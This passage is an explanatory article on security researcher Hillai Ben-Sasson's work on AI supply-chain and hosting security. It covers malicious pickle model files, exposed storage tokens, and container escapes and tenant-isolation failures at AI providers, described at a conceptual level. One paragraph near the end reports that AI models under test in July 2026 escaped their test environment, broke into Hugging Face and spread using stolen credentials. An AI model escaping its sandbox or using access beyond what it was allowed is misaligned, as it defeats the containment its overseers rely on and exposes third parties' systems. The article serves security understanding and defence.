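# Hillai Ben-Sasson on AI supply-chain security and treating models as code

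## Ben-Sasson's work and the concepts behind it

Hillai Ben-Sasson is a senior security researcher in Israel at Wiz, a cloud-security company that Google owns. Since 2023, he and his colleagues have looked for ways to break into the services that store, train and run AI models, and have reported the flaws they found to the companies responsible. Throughout this work, they argue that anyone who takes an AI model from somebody else should treat it like a program from a stranger, and that companies running such models for many customers need stronger barriers between those customers.

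The argument matters because most organisations use models that someone else trained. They download a model or rent one from a company that runs it for them, so they depend on a supply chain, the outside components that go into a finished product. In a 2024 post about Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, Wiz said that more than 70% of cloud environments contained AI services.

### Profile and public record

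Wiz lists Ben-Sasson's specialities as web applications, application security and flaws in complex systems. The posts under his name on the company's site go well beyond AI, and include one on a misconfigured Microsoft application that let the team change Bing's search results and another on Ingress NGINX, software that routes traffic in many cloud systems. His AI research reflects that background, dealing mostly with the infrastructure around models and very little with how the models behave.

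Wiz also notes his place on the Most Valuable Researchers leaderboard of the Microsoft Security Response Center, the office that handles reports of flaws in Microsoft's products. Researchers earn points for each valid report, and Microsoft publicly thanks the hundred with the most points, as it did for the twelve months to June 2023 in *Congratulations to the MSRC 2023 Most Valuable Security Researchers!* (2023). A place on the list is good evidence of skill at finding flaws, but it has no bearing on whether a general argument about AI is right.

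His public record on AI runs as follows:

- 18 September 2023: Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a blog post.
- 17 July 2024: Wiz's *SAPwned*, a blog post on SAP AI Core, a service of the business-software company SAP for training and running models.
- August 2024: a talk at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas, probably with Sagi Tzadik of Wiz; the abstract is in Thinkst's *Isolation or Hallucination* (2024).
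- 29 April 2025: Wiz's *The Problem with AI Cloud* (2025), a talk at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco, with Tzadik.
- 1 July 2025: a talk on cloud providers at the fwd:cloudsec conference, with Andres Riancho of Wiz, on the programme page pretalx's *Hillai Ben-Sasson*.
- 6 August 2025: Ben-Sasson and Riancho's *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (2025), a talk at Black Hat.
- 25 March 2026: Wiz's *AI Security in the Wild*, a talk at RSAC with Dan Segev, Wiz's field chief technology officer for data and AI.

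The 2024 entry includes "probably" because two Black Hat speaker pages, *Hillai Ben-Sasson* (2024) and *Sagi Tzadik* (2024), list the men at that August's conference but don't link either to a session. Both men signed the SAP post, which announces the talk as the team's own.

Google (2026) completed its purchase of Wiz on 11 March 2026, before the last talk and a year after announcing the deal. Wiz joined Google Cloud but kept its brand and its customers on rival clouds. Ben-Sasson's employer is now part of a large cloud provider, the kind of company whose habits he criticises, though both posts and the first talk came before Google announced the deal. Wiz already had a commercial interest in this research because it sells tools that watch for faults like the ones its researchers publish, and the Microsoft post includes a passage on how customers can use them.

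### Who wrote and said what

Nearly all of this is joint work. The Microsoft and SAP posts close with the same five names: Ben-Sasson, Shir Tamari, Nir Ohfeld, Tzadik and Ronen Shustin. TechTarget's *Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data* credits the Microsoft post only to Ben-Sasson and Ronny Greenberg, a security consultant to the research team, and Wiz also lists it under Greenberg. The Hacker News' *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Expose Customer Data to Cyber Attacks* (2024) attributes a sentence from the SAP post to Ben-Sasson alone. It is fair, then, to treat both posts as statements of his views, as long as his co-signers are credited too.

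Two other Wiz posts are better credited to the team than to Ben-Sasson. The one on Hugging Face, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft* dates to 4 April, lists him last of five and does not appear among the posts on his Wiz profile. The other is *The risk in malicious AI models*, on the hosting company Replicate, and The Hacker News' *Replicate AI Service* (2024) attributes its words to Tamari and Tzadik. The best-known sentence in the series, "AI models in practice are actually code", appears in both posts, so it also belongs to the team. Among the posts that list Ben-Sasson first, the SAP post has the closest wording, describing models and training procedures as "essentially code".

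Comments on the research by Tamari, Ami Luttwak and Segev are not evidence of Ben-Sasson's own opinion. Tamari, Wiz's head of research, told TechTarget that practically anyone could have found the exposed Microsoft data. Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz and its chief technology officer, leads the research team, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Ami Luttwak*. Segev shared a stage with Ben-Sasson in 2026.

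### A model's path from training to a customer's server

Suppose a university group trains a model to recognise diseased leaves in photographs. During training, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers match the labels on thousands of example pictures. When training ends, the weights exist only in one computer's working memory, so the group saves them to disk in a model file. A model file holds a trained model's weights and sometimes other instructions.

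Serialization turns objects in a program's memory into a file, and deserialization loads them back. The group probably works in Python, the usual language for machine learning, which has its own serialization format, pickle. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the saved objects, and one permitted step is to call a function with given inputs. This makes pickle convenient, since a researcher can save almost any object without designing a format for it. It also lets whoever writes the file choose which functions run on the computer of whoever opens it. Security researchers call this arbitrary code execution, which means getting a computer to run instructions of the attacker's choice. It happens while the file loads, before the model is used on any leaves. Pickle is prone to this "by design", as the Microsoft post puts it, because the loader is doing what its makers built it to do.

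Safetensors, a newer alternative to pickle, stores only the arrays of numbers and a description of them, with no code to execute. Hugging Face advises its users to choose it and to keep pickle files out of production systems.

Next the group shares its model by uploading the file to a public repository such as Hugging Face, or by posting a download link beside its program code. A farm-software company finds the model, sees a respectable university's name on it, and downloads it. The company trusts the name because it has no practical way to read and judge millions of weights. An attacker can therefore reach the company by changing the file at the source, without breaching the company's own defences. This is a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with a component that others trust and use in order to harm them through it. A badly set permission can be enough to allow one. In the Microsoft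 case, the link that Microsoft's researchers gave people for downloading models also let anyone who had it overwrite them.

The farm company now has to run the model on its customers' photographs. Engineers call this stage inference, which means using a trained model to produce predictions. It often requires graphics processors (GPUs), expensive chips that do many calculations in parallel. Many companies rent them from an AI service provider, which hosts, trains or runs models for many customers on shared machines. Replicate and SAP AI Core are AI service providers, and Hugging Face is both a provider and a repository.

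A provider usually runs each model in a container, a packaged program that runs apart from others but shares the host's operating-system kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices. Replicate's packaging tool, Cog, combines a model with the software libraries it depends on and a small web server that receives requests. It produces a container image, which the customer uploads. The choice between pickle and Safetensors matters less here because, even if the weights are plain numbers, the package also contains ordinary programs that the customer wrote or chose.

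Containers share the host machine's kernel, which makes them light and cheap to run but isolates a hostile program less than a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. In a container escape, a program breaks out of its container and reaches the host. Containers with AI models have an extra point of contact with the host because they need access to the graphics processor. Many providers rely on the same software for that access, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Ben-Sasson and Riancho's 2025 talks were about a flaw in that toolkit.

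Each customer of the provider is a tenant. The farm company may share a machine with a hospital and a bank without knowing it, and tenant isolation is the set of barriers that keeps each of them from reaching the others' data or programs. An intruder can get around these barriers without a container escape if the internal network is open enough. Moving from the first compromised system to others on the same network is called lateral movement. It often depends on secrets, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let a person or program into a system.

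Secrets pile up around AI services because models need data, which is usually stored somewhere else. If the farm company wants the provider to retrain the model on its photographs, it must give the provider a key to the storage where it keeps them. The Wiz team's test account on SAP AI Core held credentials for three outside services: its Amazon cloud storage, an SAP database, and the site from which it fetched its container images. Anyone who steals such keys can directly enter the customer's other systems. Some keys also allow writing, so an intruder could use them to alter the models or container images that a provider distributes to everyone, turning a break-in at one company into a supply-chain attack on many.

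Ben-Sasson's work on AI providers concerns attacks on the infrastructure that runs a model. The Hugging Face post distinguishes these from attacks on the model itself and on the application that uses its predictions. Someone could attack the leaf model with a doctored photograph that makes it give a wrong answer. They could attack the application by getting the model to produce text that the application passes, unchecked, to a database as a command. An attacker targeting the infrastructure uses a malicious model file to take control of the machine and gain access to whatever it can reach.

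### The argument in three claims

Ben-Sasson's argument is spread over several posts and talks, and it comes down to three claims about models, providers and adopters.

Ben-Sasson treats AI models as code. In the SAP post, he and his co-signers trace the whole chain of faults to attackers' ability to run malicious models and training procedures on the service. If models are code, opening an unknown model warrants as much suspicion as running an unknown program, and the Microsoft post accordingly recommends that security teams "review and sanitize AI models from external sources". The claim is literally true of a pickle file or a container, but harder to defend for a file that holds only numbers.

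Providers must isolate the models they run and guard their secrets. This follows from the claim that models are code, since a company that runs its customers' models routinely runs strangers' programs. The SAP post opens with the question "Does AI have an isolation problem?", and its five signers answer that the industry must improve its "isolation and sandboxing standards". Sandboxing means confining a program so that it can do little damage. Guarding secrets matters because the keys an intruder can reach largely determine how far the damage spreads when a barrier fails.

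Adopters must secure the whole system around a model. "AI security is first and foremost infrastructure security," Ben-Sasson told SiliconANGLE (2025), and the slides from his talk with Riancho that August list some of the parts: inference servers, training frameworks, databases that AI applications search, and graphics processor drivers. The Microsoft post also recommends that security staff work closely with data scientists, who tend to move large amounts of data with little oversight. This claim depends least on how anyone stores a model. The farm company could choose Safetensors, check every file it downloads, and still expose its customers' photographs through an unpatched server or a sharing link that grants too much access.

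## Why Ben-Sasson says a model is code

Ben-Sasson's claim that models are code began as a remark about the pickle file format and broadened over the next ten months. In September 2023, he and his co-signers at Wiz wrote only that pickle is prone to code execution "by design". In their April 2024 post on Hugging Face, the team wrote that AI models in general "in practice are actually code" and that using an untrusted model "is equivalent to including untrusted code within your application". In the July 2024 post on SAP, Wiz also described training procedures as "essentially code".

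The different settings explain some of this drift. Microsoft's researchers were distributing files, while Hugging Face and SAP were running whatever their customers sent them. A customer of SAP AI Core supplies a configuration file, and the service starts a matching container, so the Wiz team could run its own programs there before it had found any flaws. "Essentially code" is a plain description in that setting, but it is more contestable as a statement about every model file that anyone downloads.

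The reasoning is roughly as follows, though none of the posts lays it out in order. Using a third party's model often means running instructions that its author chose. Anyone who can alter the file on its way to the user can replace those instructions. Yet organisations treat the file as data, like a photograph, and skip the checks they run on new software. They should therefore treat the file as untrusted code.

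The word "often" is important because some model files contain no instructions. The claim about skipped checks is plausible but has little support. Wiz wrote that people very commonly treat models as black boxes and that few tools can examine them, but it offered no survey of what companies do.

### How a pickle file runs code

Suppose an engineer at the farm-software company downloads the university's leaf model as a PyTorch file. PyTorch is a widely used machine-learning library, and it saves models with pickle. The engineer calls PyTorch's loading function, and the following happens:

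1. The loader opens the file, which is usually a ZIP archive, and finds the pickle inside.
2. A small interpreter that comes with Python reads the pickle one instruction at a time. Most instructions create something harmless, such as a number or a list, and put it on a stack of working values.
3. Some instructions contain the name of a function, which the interpreter fetches from the software on the engineer's computer.
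4. Another instruction makes the interpreter call that function with inputs from the stack and put the result back.
5. At a stop instruction, the interpreter returns whatever is on top of the stack. If all is well, that is the model.

Legitimate files use function calls too. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that saves an array of weights as an instruction to call its own function for reading weights. A malicious file names a different function, such as one that passes commands to the operating system. The interpreter calls it in the same way, with all the privileges of the program that opened the file. Loading may then finish normally, with no sign to the user that anything is wrong. The Wiz team's doctored copy of GPT-2, an older language model, still answered ordinary questions.

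Security researchers have warned about this since 2011, and attackers do use it. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the machine, and note that almost all the malicious models found there use pickle. Insiders can use it too. The PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki pointed in *BC-Breaking Change* to an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who attacked large training runs partly by planting such code in checkpoints, the saved states of a model.

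### The Microsoft exposure

Microsoft's accident could have let a stranger change models at their source. In 2023 the Wiz team was scanning the internet for badly configured cloud storage when it found robust-models-transfer, a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. Microsoft's AI researchers used it to share code and image-recognition models, and they instructed readers to download the models through a link to Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

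The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed web address that gives anyone who has it access to a storage account. Whoever creates the token chooses how much of the account it covers, what its holder may do there and when it expires. Readers of the repository needed only to read the model files, but Microsoft's token gave them full control of the whole account until October 2051.

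Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees on Teams, Microsoft's chat service. An administrator could easily have missed the problem, because Azure still showed the account as private and kept no record of tokens of this type.

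The timeline, as Wiz gives it, covers just over three years:

- 20 July 2020: the token first appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021.
- 6 October 2021: the day after it expires, a new expiry date gives it another thirty years.
- 22 June 2023: Wiz reports the link to Microsoft.
- 24 June 2023: Microsoft invalidates the token.
- 7 July 2023: Microsoft replaces the token on GitHub.
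- 16 August 2023: Microsoft finishes its internal investigation.
- 18 September 2023: both companies publish their accounts.

The accident bears on the argument about code because full control included permission to overwrite files. A stranger could have replaced the shared models with malicious ones, and people who followed Microsoft's instructions would have loaded them. The attack could only have reached people who downloaded and loaded a model after the change, so Wiz overstated the risk when it wrote that "every user who trusts Microsoft's GitHub repository" would have been infected. Neither company reported any sign that anyone had tried it.

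Microsoft (2023) replied that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It attributed the incident to an employee's overly permissive token and denied any flaw in Azure. It described the data as two former employees' backups and their messages with colleagues, which is consistent with Wiz's count of 359 people. Microsoft also disclosed that its scanning system had detected the link, but the finding had been wrongly marked as a false positive. It did not mention the permission to overwrite files, so the public record does not show whether anyone checked the shared models for changes.

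Ben-Sasson and his co-authors wrongly described the model files, whose names end in ".ckpt", as a format that Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow produces with pickle. A checkpoint in TensorFlow's current format consists of an index file and separate files of binary data, and does not use pickle. Several libraries use the ".ckpt" ending, and everything else about these models points to PyTorch. The same research project's models appear in Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023), a Hugging Face repository that dates from 7 July 2023, the day Microsoft replaced its link. The lab's training library, which Madry Lab's *robustness package* documents, is built on PyTorch, and Madry Lab's *robustness.train module* specifies PyTorch's loader for its checkpoints. Wiz was still right about pickle, and its warning about replaced models stands.

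### Five cases

"Models are code" is literally true of only some of the things people call models, depending on what comes with the weights.

A pickle file is code. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides model formats into code-based ones, such as pickle, which carry instructions for rebuilding objects, and data-based ones, which allow only content that fits a fixed description. A restricted loader can block some of a pickle file's instructions, but the file still contains them.

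A model packaged as a container is even more clearly code. The provider has to run the customer's programs to get any output from the model, so an attacker doesn't need to exploit a file format.

The claim that a model is code fails for a plain Safetensors file, which contains nothing to execute. The user's own software determines what happens to the numbers in it. Hugging Face reports that the security firm Trail of Bits audited the format, and Kellas and colleagues count it as secure. A malformed file could still exploit a bug in the program that reads it, but the same is true of photographs, which are not considered code.

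Some Safetensors models need custom Python code to run. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) points out that the format carries only weights, so the model's architecture, the program that defines how the numbers combine, has to come from somewhere else. For a common design it comes from a library the user already has, but the author of an unusual model may publish Python files next to the weights, and running the model means running those files. The claim that a model is code is then literally true of the whole download, although the weights file itself is harmless. Such code can also arrive through PyTorch's function for fetching a model from a code repository. According to *pypi torch 2.11.0*, that function now requires the user's confirmation before it runs code from a source that is not on the trusted list, where previously it only gave a warning.

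Weights can also cause harm without any executable code in the file. Suppose doctored training pictures had taught the university's leaf model to call any diseased leaf healthy if a small blue sticker appeared in the photograph. Its file would contain only numbers and would pass every check for hidden instructions. A sandbox would not help either, because the harm lies in the model's answer, which the farm company wants to let out. Calling these weights code suggests the wrong defences, although they are loosely like a program in that somebody else has determined what they do and the user cannot read them. The company would need to test the model's behaviour and limit what its answers can trigger.

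The broad wording is still defensible in practice because people often do not know which kind of model file they have. Ohayon and colleagues note that some software fetches models from a remote repository without telling the user. Until someone has checked what a download contains, it is safer to treat it as untrusted code. Someone who has checked and found a plain Safetensors file can reasonably worry less about hidden instructions and more about the model's answers.

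### Hugging Face's policy on pickle

Hugging Face had to apply this argument to a site where many people still shared pickle files. In its 2024 reply to the Wiz research, it listed three options: ban pickle, do nothing, or permit it while reducing the risk. It chose the third "for now" and did not rule out ending support for pickle later. It would scan the files, put clear warnings on dangerous ones, document the risks and promote Safetensors. It had also strengthened the barriers around the machines that run models.

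Hugging Face warned users about pickle models instead of banning them because many uses of pickle were low-risk or only for testing, and a ban would have disrupted people's work. It also complained that the developers of the underlying libraries and the large technology and security companies had been "largely silent" and had left it to pay for the solutions. The policy's weakness is that a warning leaves the decision to the user. At the time of the Wiz team's research, Hugging Face still ran pickle models on its own servers after labelling them dangerous.

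Pickle remained common a year later. Kellas and colleagues examined repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% contained pickle models in March 2025. People downloaded those repositories 2.1 billion times a month, up from 500 million two years earlier, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The total overstates how often people load pickles, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered Safetensors. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool accounted for 95.7% of the moves to Safetensors, and that 98.7% of the repositories that used it kept their old PyTorch files, which helps explain why so many offer both formats.

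Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle models in 929, or 9.3%. This suggests that developers of popular new models have mostly stopped using pickle, while older files stay in circulation. The figure is not directly comparable with the 44.9% that Kellas and colleagues found, because they counted old repositories as well as new ones. The 929 include repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and people download the most popular model among the 929 7.2 million times a month. Pickle may be more common outside the popular repositories. Ohayon and colleagues report that over two recent quarters people uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle files to Hugging Face, against about 900,000 in Safetensors, although a count of files can include saved training settings as well as models.

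### Scanners and safer loading

The policy relies heavily on scanners, which inspect a pickle without loading it. Most compare the functions named in a file with a list of safe or dangerous ones. This works poorly because harmless and malicious files can use the same functions. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, one of the scanners that Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. The 706 models included all 21 popular files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe.

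Scan results vary greatly with the files tested. On a collection that Ohayon and colleagues assembled, PickleScan caught 97% of the malicious files but also flagged every harmless one. On the collection from the PickleBall study, it again caught 97% but wrongly flagged only about 7% of the harmless files. Users who see many false alarms have good reason to start ignoring the warnings, which are the main protection Hugging Face offers them.

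Scanners also miss attacks. Some fail to open a compressed file that PyTorch or another library would load, so they never scan the pickle inside. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Newer tools do better in their makers' own tests. DITTO, which follows how a file uses each function instead of just checking its name, found all 92 malicious models in a benchmark its makers assembled and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Attackers have not yet had time to adapt to DITTO.

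PyTorch's developers instead changed the loader. In its "weights only" mode, the interpreter accepts only a short list of functions needed to rebuild arrays of numbers, and it rejects any file that uses anything else. The mode was optional until version 2.6, when PyTorch made it the default and called the change an important security improvement. Users now get some protection even if they don't know about pickle's dangers.

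The restriction also stops some legitimate models from loading. Kellas and colleagues found that of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 15.4% contained at least one model that the safe mode would reject. Some library developers switch the mode off so that their models will load, which leaves their users without its protection. The researchers' loader, PickleBall, creates a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It blocked every malicious model in their tests but also rejected about a fifth of the harmless ones.

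The safe mode has also had serious flaws. In April 2025 OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, recorded that a malicious file could run an attacker's commands even with the mode switched on. The entry rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces a description by Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointing out that PyTorch's documentation had called this way of loading safe. Users who had turned the mode on for that reason were therefore exposed without knowing it. Version 2.6, which made the mode the default, also fixed the flaw.

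A second flaw followed in January 2026, with a severity of 8.8 in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026). A malicious file could corrupt the computer's memory while loading in safe mode, and might run code as a result. PyTorch 2.10 fixed the flaw, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists older PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as still vulnerable. Both flaws support Ben-Sasson's advice for pickle files, because they show that a filter on the file's instructions can fail and that the machine loading the file needs its own protection.

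## What he asks of AI providers: isolation and care of secrets

In the SAP post, Ben-Sasson and his four co-signers at Wiz argue that AI services are "more susceptible to tenant isolation vulnerabilities" because letting customers run models amounts to letting them run arbitrary code. Their evidence comes from break-ins at SAP AI Core, Hugging Face and Replicate, and later from a flaw in NVIDIA's software that affected many providers.

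### SAP AI Core

SAP AI Core runs on Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes starts containers in pods, small groups that share a network connection. The Wiz team started as an ordinary customer, and Kovacs pointed out in *SAP AI Core Vulnerabilities Allowed Service Takeover, Customer Data Access* that the attack needed only basic permissions.

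SAP had fenced in the pod where the team's programs ran. The pod's traffic went through a proxy, a go-between program that kept it off most of the internal network, and an automatic check rejected risky settings such as running with administrator rights. The team got past these restrictions and took over the service through five flaws:

1. SAP's check missed two settings. One gave the team's programs a view into the proxy's container, where they found an access token for the server that manages the proxies. The other let them run under the proxy's own user number. The network rules exempted the proxy, so they now exempted the team as well.
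2. A server that collected logs gave its full configuration to anyone on the internal network who requested it. The configuration included keys to Amazon storage holding logs from SAP's services, which SAP says were not sensitive, and from customers' pods.
3. Six shared file stores required no login. They held customers' code and training data, in folders sorted by customer number.
4. A server that installed software on the cluster also required no login. Anyone who could reach it could read credentials for SAP's internal stores of container images and software builds. Those credentials allowed writing too, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in what SAP distributed.
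5. The same server accepted installation requests from anyone. The team used it to install a package that gave them administrator rights over the whole cluster.

With administrator access, the team could have entered other customers' pods, copied their models and data, or changed the models' answers. It could also read the keys to outside services that customers had stored with SAP. The team looked up its own keys and found them all in plain text, along with an SAP key that could be used to overwrite the company's container images at Google.

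Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the affected secrets on 16 February, but twelve days later Wiz reported that it had bypassed the fix with two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the reported flaws by 15 May, and Wiz published its account on 17 July.

The post names customers' ability to run malicious models as the root cause, which is odd because SAP could not remove that ability without closing the service. The post's technical details support a more useful diagnosis. Four of the five flaws were in internal services that required no login, and the researchers conclude that SAP had treated its internal network as trusted. They write that if those services had been better protected, the attack would have been "a minor security incident". That seems right, since the team's first success only let it explore the internal network.

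### Hugging Face and Replicate

At Hugging Face, the team's doctored GPT-2 ran in a pod that could reach the cloud's metadata service, an internal address that supplies each machine with its identity and credentials. The team could use the machine's identity to read secrets and move further into the cluster. It also found a problem in Spaces, where users host small applications. A running application was well confined, but the process that built it could reach an image store shared with other customers and overwrite everything in it. Wiz recommended blocking pods from the metadata service and requiring a login for the image store. Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues. It had also become a Wiz customer, which may have influenced the two companies' praise for each other.

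At Replicate, the team's container shared a network connection with a neighbouring container. The neighbour was already logged in to a central queue that held many customers' requests, and its traffic was unencrypted. The team had no password for the queue, so it inserted its own instructions into the neighbour's open connection. In a test on a request from another of its own accounts, it received the prompt and the model's output and showed that it could alter the output. Replicate encrypted all internal traffic and removed the relevant network privileges from model containers within 24 hours, according to nickstenning's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*. Wiz called Replicate's response among the most professional it had seen. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw against customers.

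### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

None of these attacks depended on a bug in the container software. In September 2024 the Wiz team found such a bug, tracked as CVE-2024-0132, in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to graphics processors. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warned in *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) that the flaw affected versions 1.16.1 and earlier.

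The toolkit checked file paths and then used them later, after they could have changed. When a container starts, the toolkit takes certain driver files inside it and makes them available in a second folder there. It does this from the host, with the host's privileges, before the container's restrictions are all in force. It first checks that every file's path stays within the container, and then connects the files one by one. Whoever built the container could arrange its folders so that connecting the first file changed where the second path led. The toolkit did not check again, and the second path now opened onto the host's entire file system. This gave an intruder read-only access to the host's files, but the intruder could also reach the program that manages the host's containers and have it start a new one with full privileges.

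NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, as Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* also reported. Wiz withheld the technical details until version 1.17.4 closed the remaining gap.

The team meanwhile tried the flaw on the major AI platforms, and Ben-Sasson and Riancho reported that all were susceptible. What an intruder could do next varied widely. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes attacks on three providers that all began with the same exploit in an ordinary customer's container. One had "minor impact", another alerted the provider's defenders as it spread, and the third ended in "complete service takeover". According to a machine-written summary of their talk, these outcomes occurred at Azure, Replicate and DigitalOcean, respectively, and the two researchers compromised more than ten providers in all.

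On Azure Container Instances, Microsoft's service for running containers, the escape gave the team no access to other customers.

At Replicate, it again led to a central request queue, the kind of system the team had reached in January. The slides by Ben-Sasson and Riancho show that the host's files contained the queue's password. An attacker could again have read and interfered with customers' prompts and results, for private models as well as public ones. Replicate's earlier fixes had closed one route to the shared queue, but many customers' requests still passed through it. This time, the company's security staff noticed the intrusion.

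The most serious exposure was at DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, where the host held powerful credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines. The team could use these credentials to reach customers' models, source code and secrets.

SecTor's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), the abstract for a later version of the talk, attributes the different outcomes to "varying service architectures and security best practices". This comparison is the best evidence for Ben-Sasson's demands, because the flaw and the starting point were the same each time. But it covers only three providers, chosen from a larger group because they made a good contrast, so it doesn't show how common each outcome is.

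A second flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, is easy to confuse with this one. The team entered it in a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, and NVIDIA announced it that July. It had a different cause. A set-up program on the host accepted settings from the container it was preparing, so a malicious container could make the program load the attacker's code. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, which Ben-Sasson also signed, gives its severity as 9.0 out of 10. The attacks on Azure, Replicate and DigitalOcean used the 2024 flaw.

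### Four demands

Ben-Sasson and his co-authors never list their demands of providers in one place. Their posts and slides contain roughly four, and the one about secrets is the least explicit.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho wrote on their closing slide that "containers should not be a sole security barrier." In its 2025 post on the toolkit, Wiz advises designers to "assume a vulnerability", that is, to plan for the container to fail. Luttwak had already told TechTarget in August 2024 that containers are not secure enough to separate tenants (*Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers*, 2024). The toolkit's record since then supports this view, with two serious flaws and a faulty fix in less than a year.

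Providers should add a stronger barrier, preferably a virtual machine. Suppose the farm-software company, the hospital and the bank each had their own virtual machine on the shared hardware, with the toolkit running inside it. A hostile container that escaped at the farm company would reach only that company's virtual machine. This would have contained the escapes at Replicate and DigitalOcean, as long as the virtual machine held no password to a shared queue or key to the cluster. It would have made much less difference to the attacks of early 2024, in which the team mostly went around the containers through the network.

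The slides also recommend gVisor, a hardened sandbox that puts its own substitute kernel between a container and the host. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) explains that an intruder who breaks into the substitute kernel still faces tight limits on what they can request from the real one. However, Wiz had confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 affected gVisor too. The toolkit could place the host's files inside the sandbox, where isolating the kernel did little to protect them. gVisor offered some resistance, since the last step of the attack needed adjusting on some versions of Linux, but a virtual machine is safer against this kind of flaw.

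AI providers should not trust their internal networks. Every internal service should require a login, even from programs already inside the network. This would have kept the team out of SAP's log server, file stores and installation server, and it would have protected Hugging Face's shared image store. Replicate's queue did require a password, but the team got in through a connection that was already open, so internal traffic also needs encryption.

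Each secret should grant only the access its holder needs, and tenants should not be able to reach it. If DigitalOcean's host had held credentials only for its own tasks, an escape would have exposed one machine instead of the cluster. At Hugging Face, the remedy was to keep the machine's identity away from the pods running on it. The posts recommend specific repairs like this one more often than they state a general rule, but the rule is a fair reading of them, since in every successful takeover the team relied on a credential that could do too much or was too easy to find.

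### Is this an AI problem?

Cloud companies ran strangers' code long before they ran AI models, and they had isolation failures then too. In 2021, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks escaped from a container on Azure and showed that one customer could run code in other customers' environments. Palo Alto Networks' *What You Need to Know About Azurescape* calls it the first known flaw of its kind in a public cloud. Wiz also found a way into other customers' data on an Azure service for PostgreSQL databases, because the service checked the names on security certificates too loosely.

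Azure Container Instances, the service that failed in 2021, later held up best against the NVIDIA flaw. Three years of experience and repairs may explain its success better than anything to do with AI. Wiz partly accepts this in the Hugging Face post, where it blames AI companies' rapid growth and asks for security practices like those of the big public clouds. But SAP is a large, old software company and its AI service was still compromised, so the explanation has to depend on the maturity of the particular service rather than the company.

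Wiz has not shown that AI services are more prone to isolation failures, because it has not compared them with other services that run customers' code. It is easier to defend the claim that these failures do more damage in AI services, even if they are no more frequent. Most providers depend on the same NVIDIA software, so one flaw can affect nearly all of them, and training services hold keys to their customers' most valuable data.

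The providers can also reply that they fixed the flaws and that no customer was harmed. Wiz wrote that no customer data was compromised at SAP or Replicate. But Ben-Sasson told TechTarget, "We accessed millions of confidential AI artifacts", referring to models, data sets and code. Both statements can be true only if "compromised" excludes what the researchers could see. Customers were safe because the people who got in were researchers who reported what they found.

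In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI (2026) was testing left their test environment, broke into Hugging Face, and used credentials they collected there to spread through several internal clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). One stolen key was for Tailscale, a networking product. Its maker says that safer defaults and credentials tied to a particular program's identity could have reduced the risk.

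*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, by Ben-Sasson's colleagues Read and McCarthy (2026), reports that at least nine platforms for AI developers disclosed security incidents that October. By 3 November, Read and McCarthy had added three more. The attackers were looking for stored keys, especially keys to paid AI models. Three of the companies traced their incidents to credential access, and one of them, Zeabur, is shutting down as a result. With one stolen key, thieves made about 800,000 requests to AI models in thirty hours. These incidents strongly support Ben-Sasson's demand that providers take care of secrets. They are weaker evidence for his demand for virtual machines, because most of the companies are still working out how the attackers got in.

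Cost is the best argument against the stronger barriers. A virtual machine for each customer uses more memory and starts more slowly than a container, and it makes expensive graphics processors harder to share. Strict controls also slow people down. OpenAI said it had tightened its own after the July incident "at the cost of research velocity". Hugging Face described its efforts to keep supporting pickle safely, including dividing up its systems, as a burden on its engineers. A small provider might reasonably give separate virtual machines to customers who upload their own containers and let those who only send prompts to the provider's models share machines. But cost is a poor excuse for failures that are inexpensive to prevent. SAP, for example, could have put a login on its installation server without buying any hardware.

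## His advice to organisations that adopt AI

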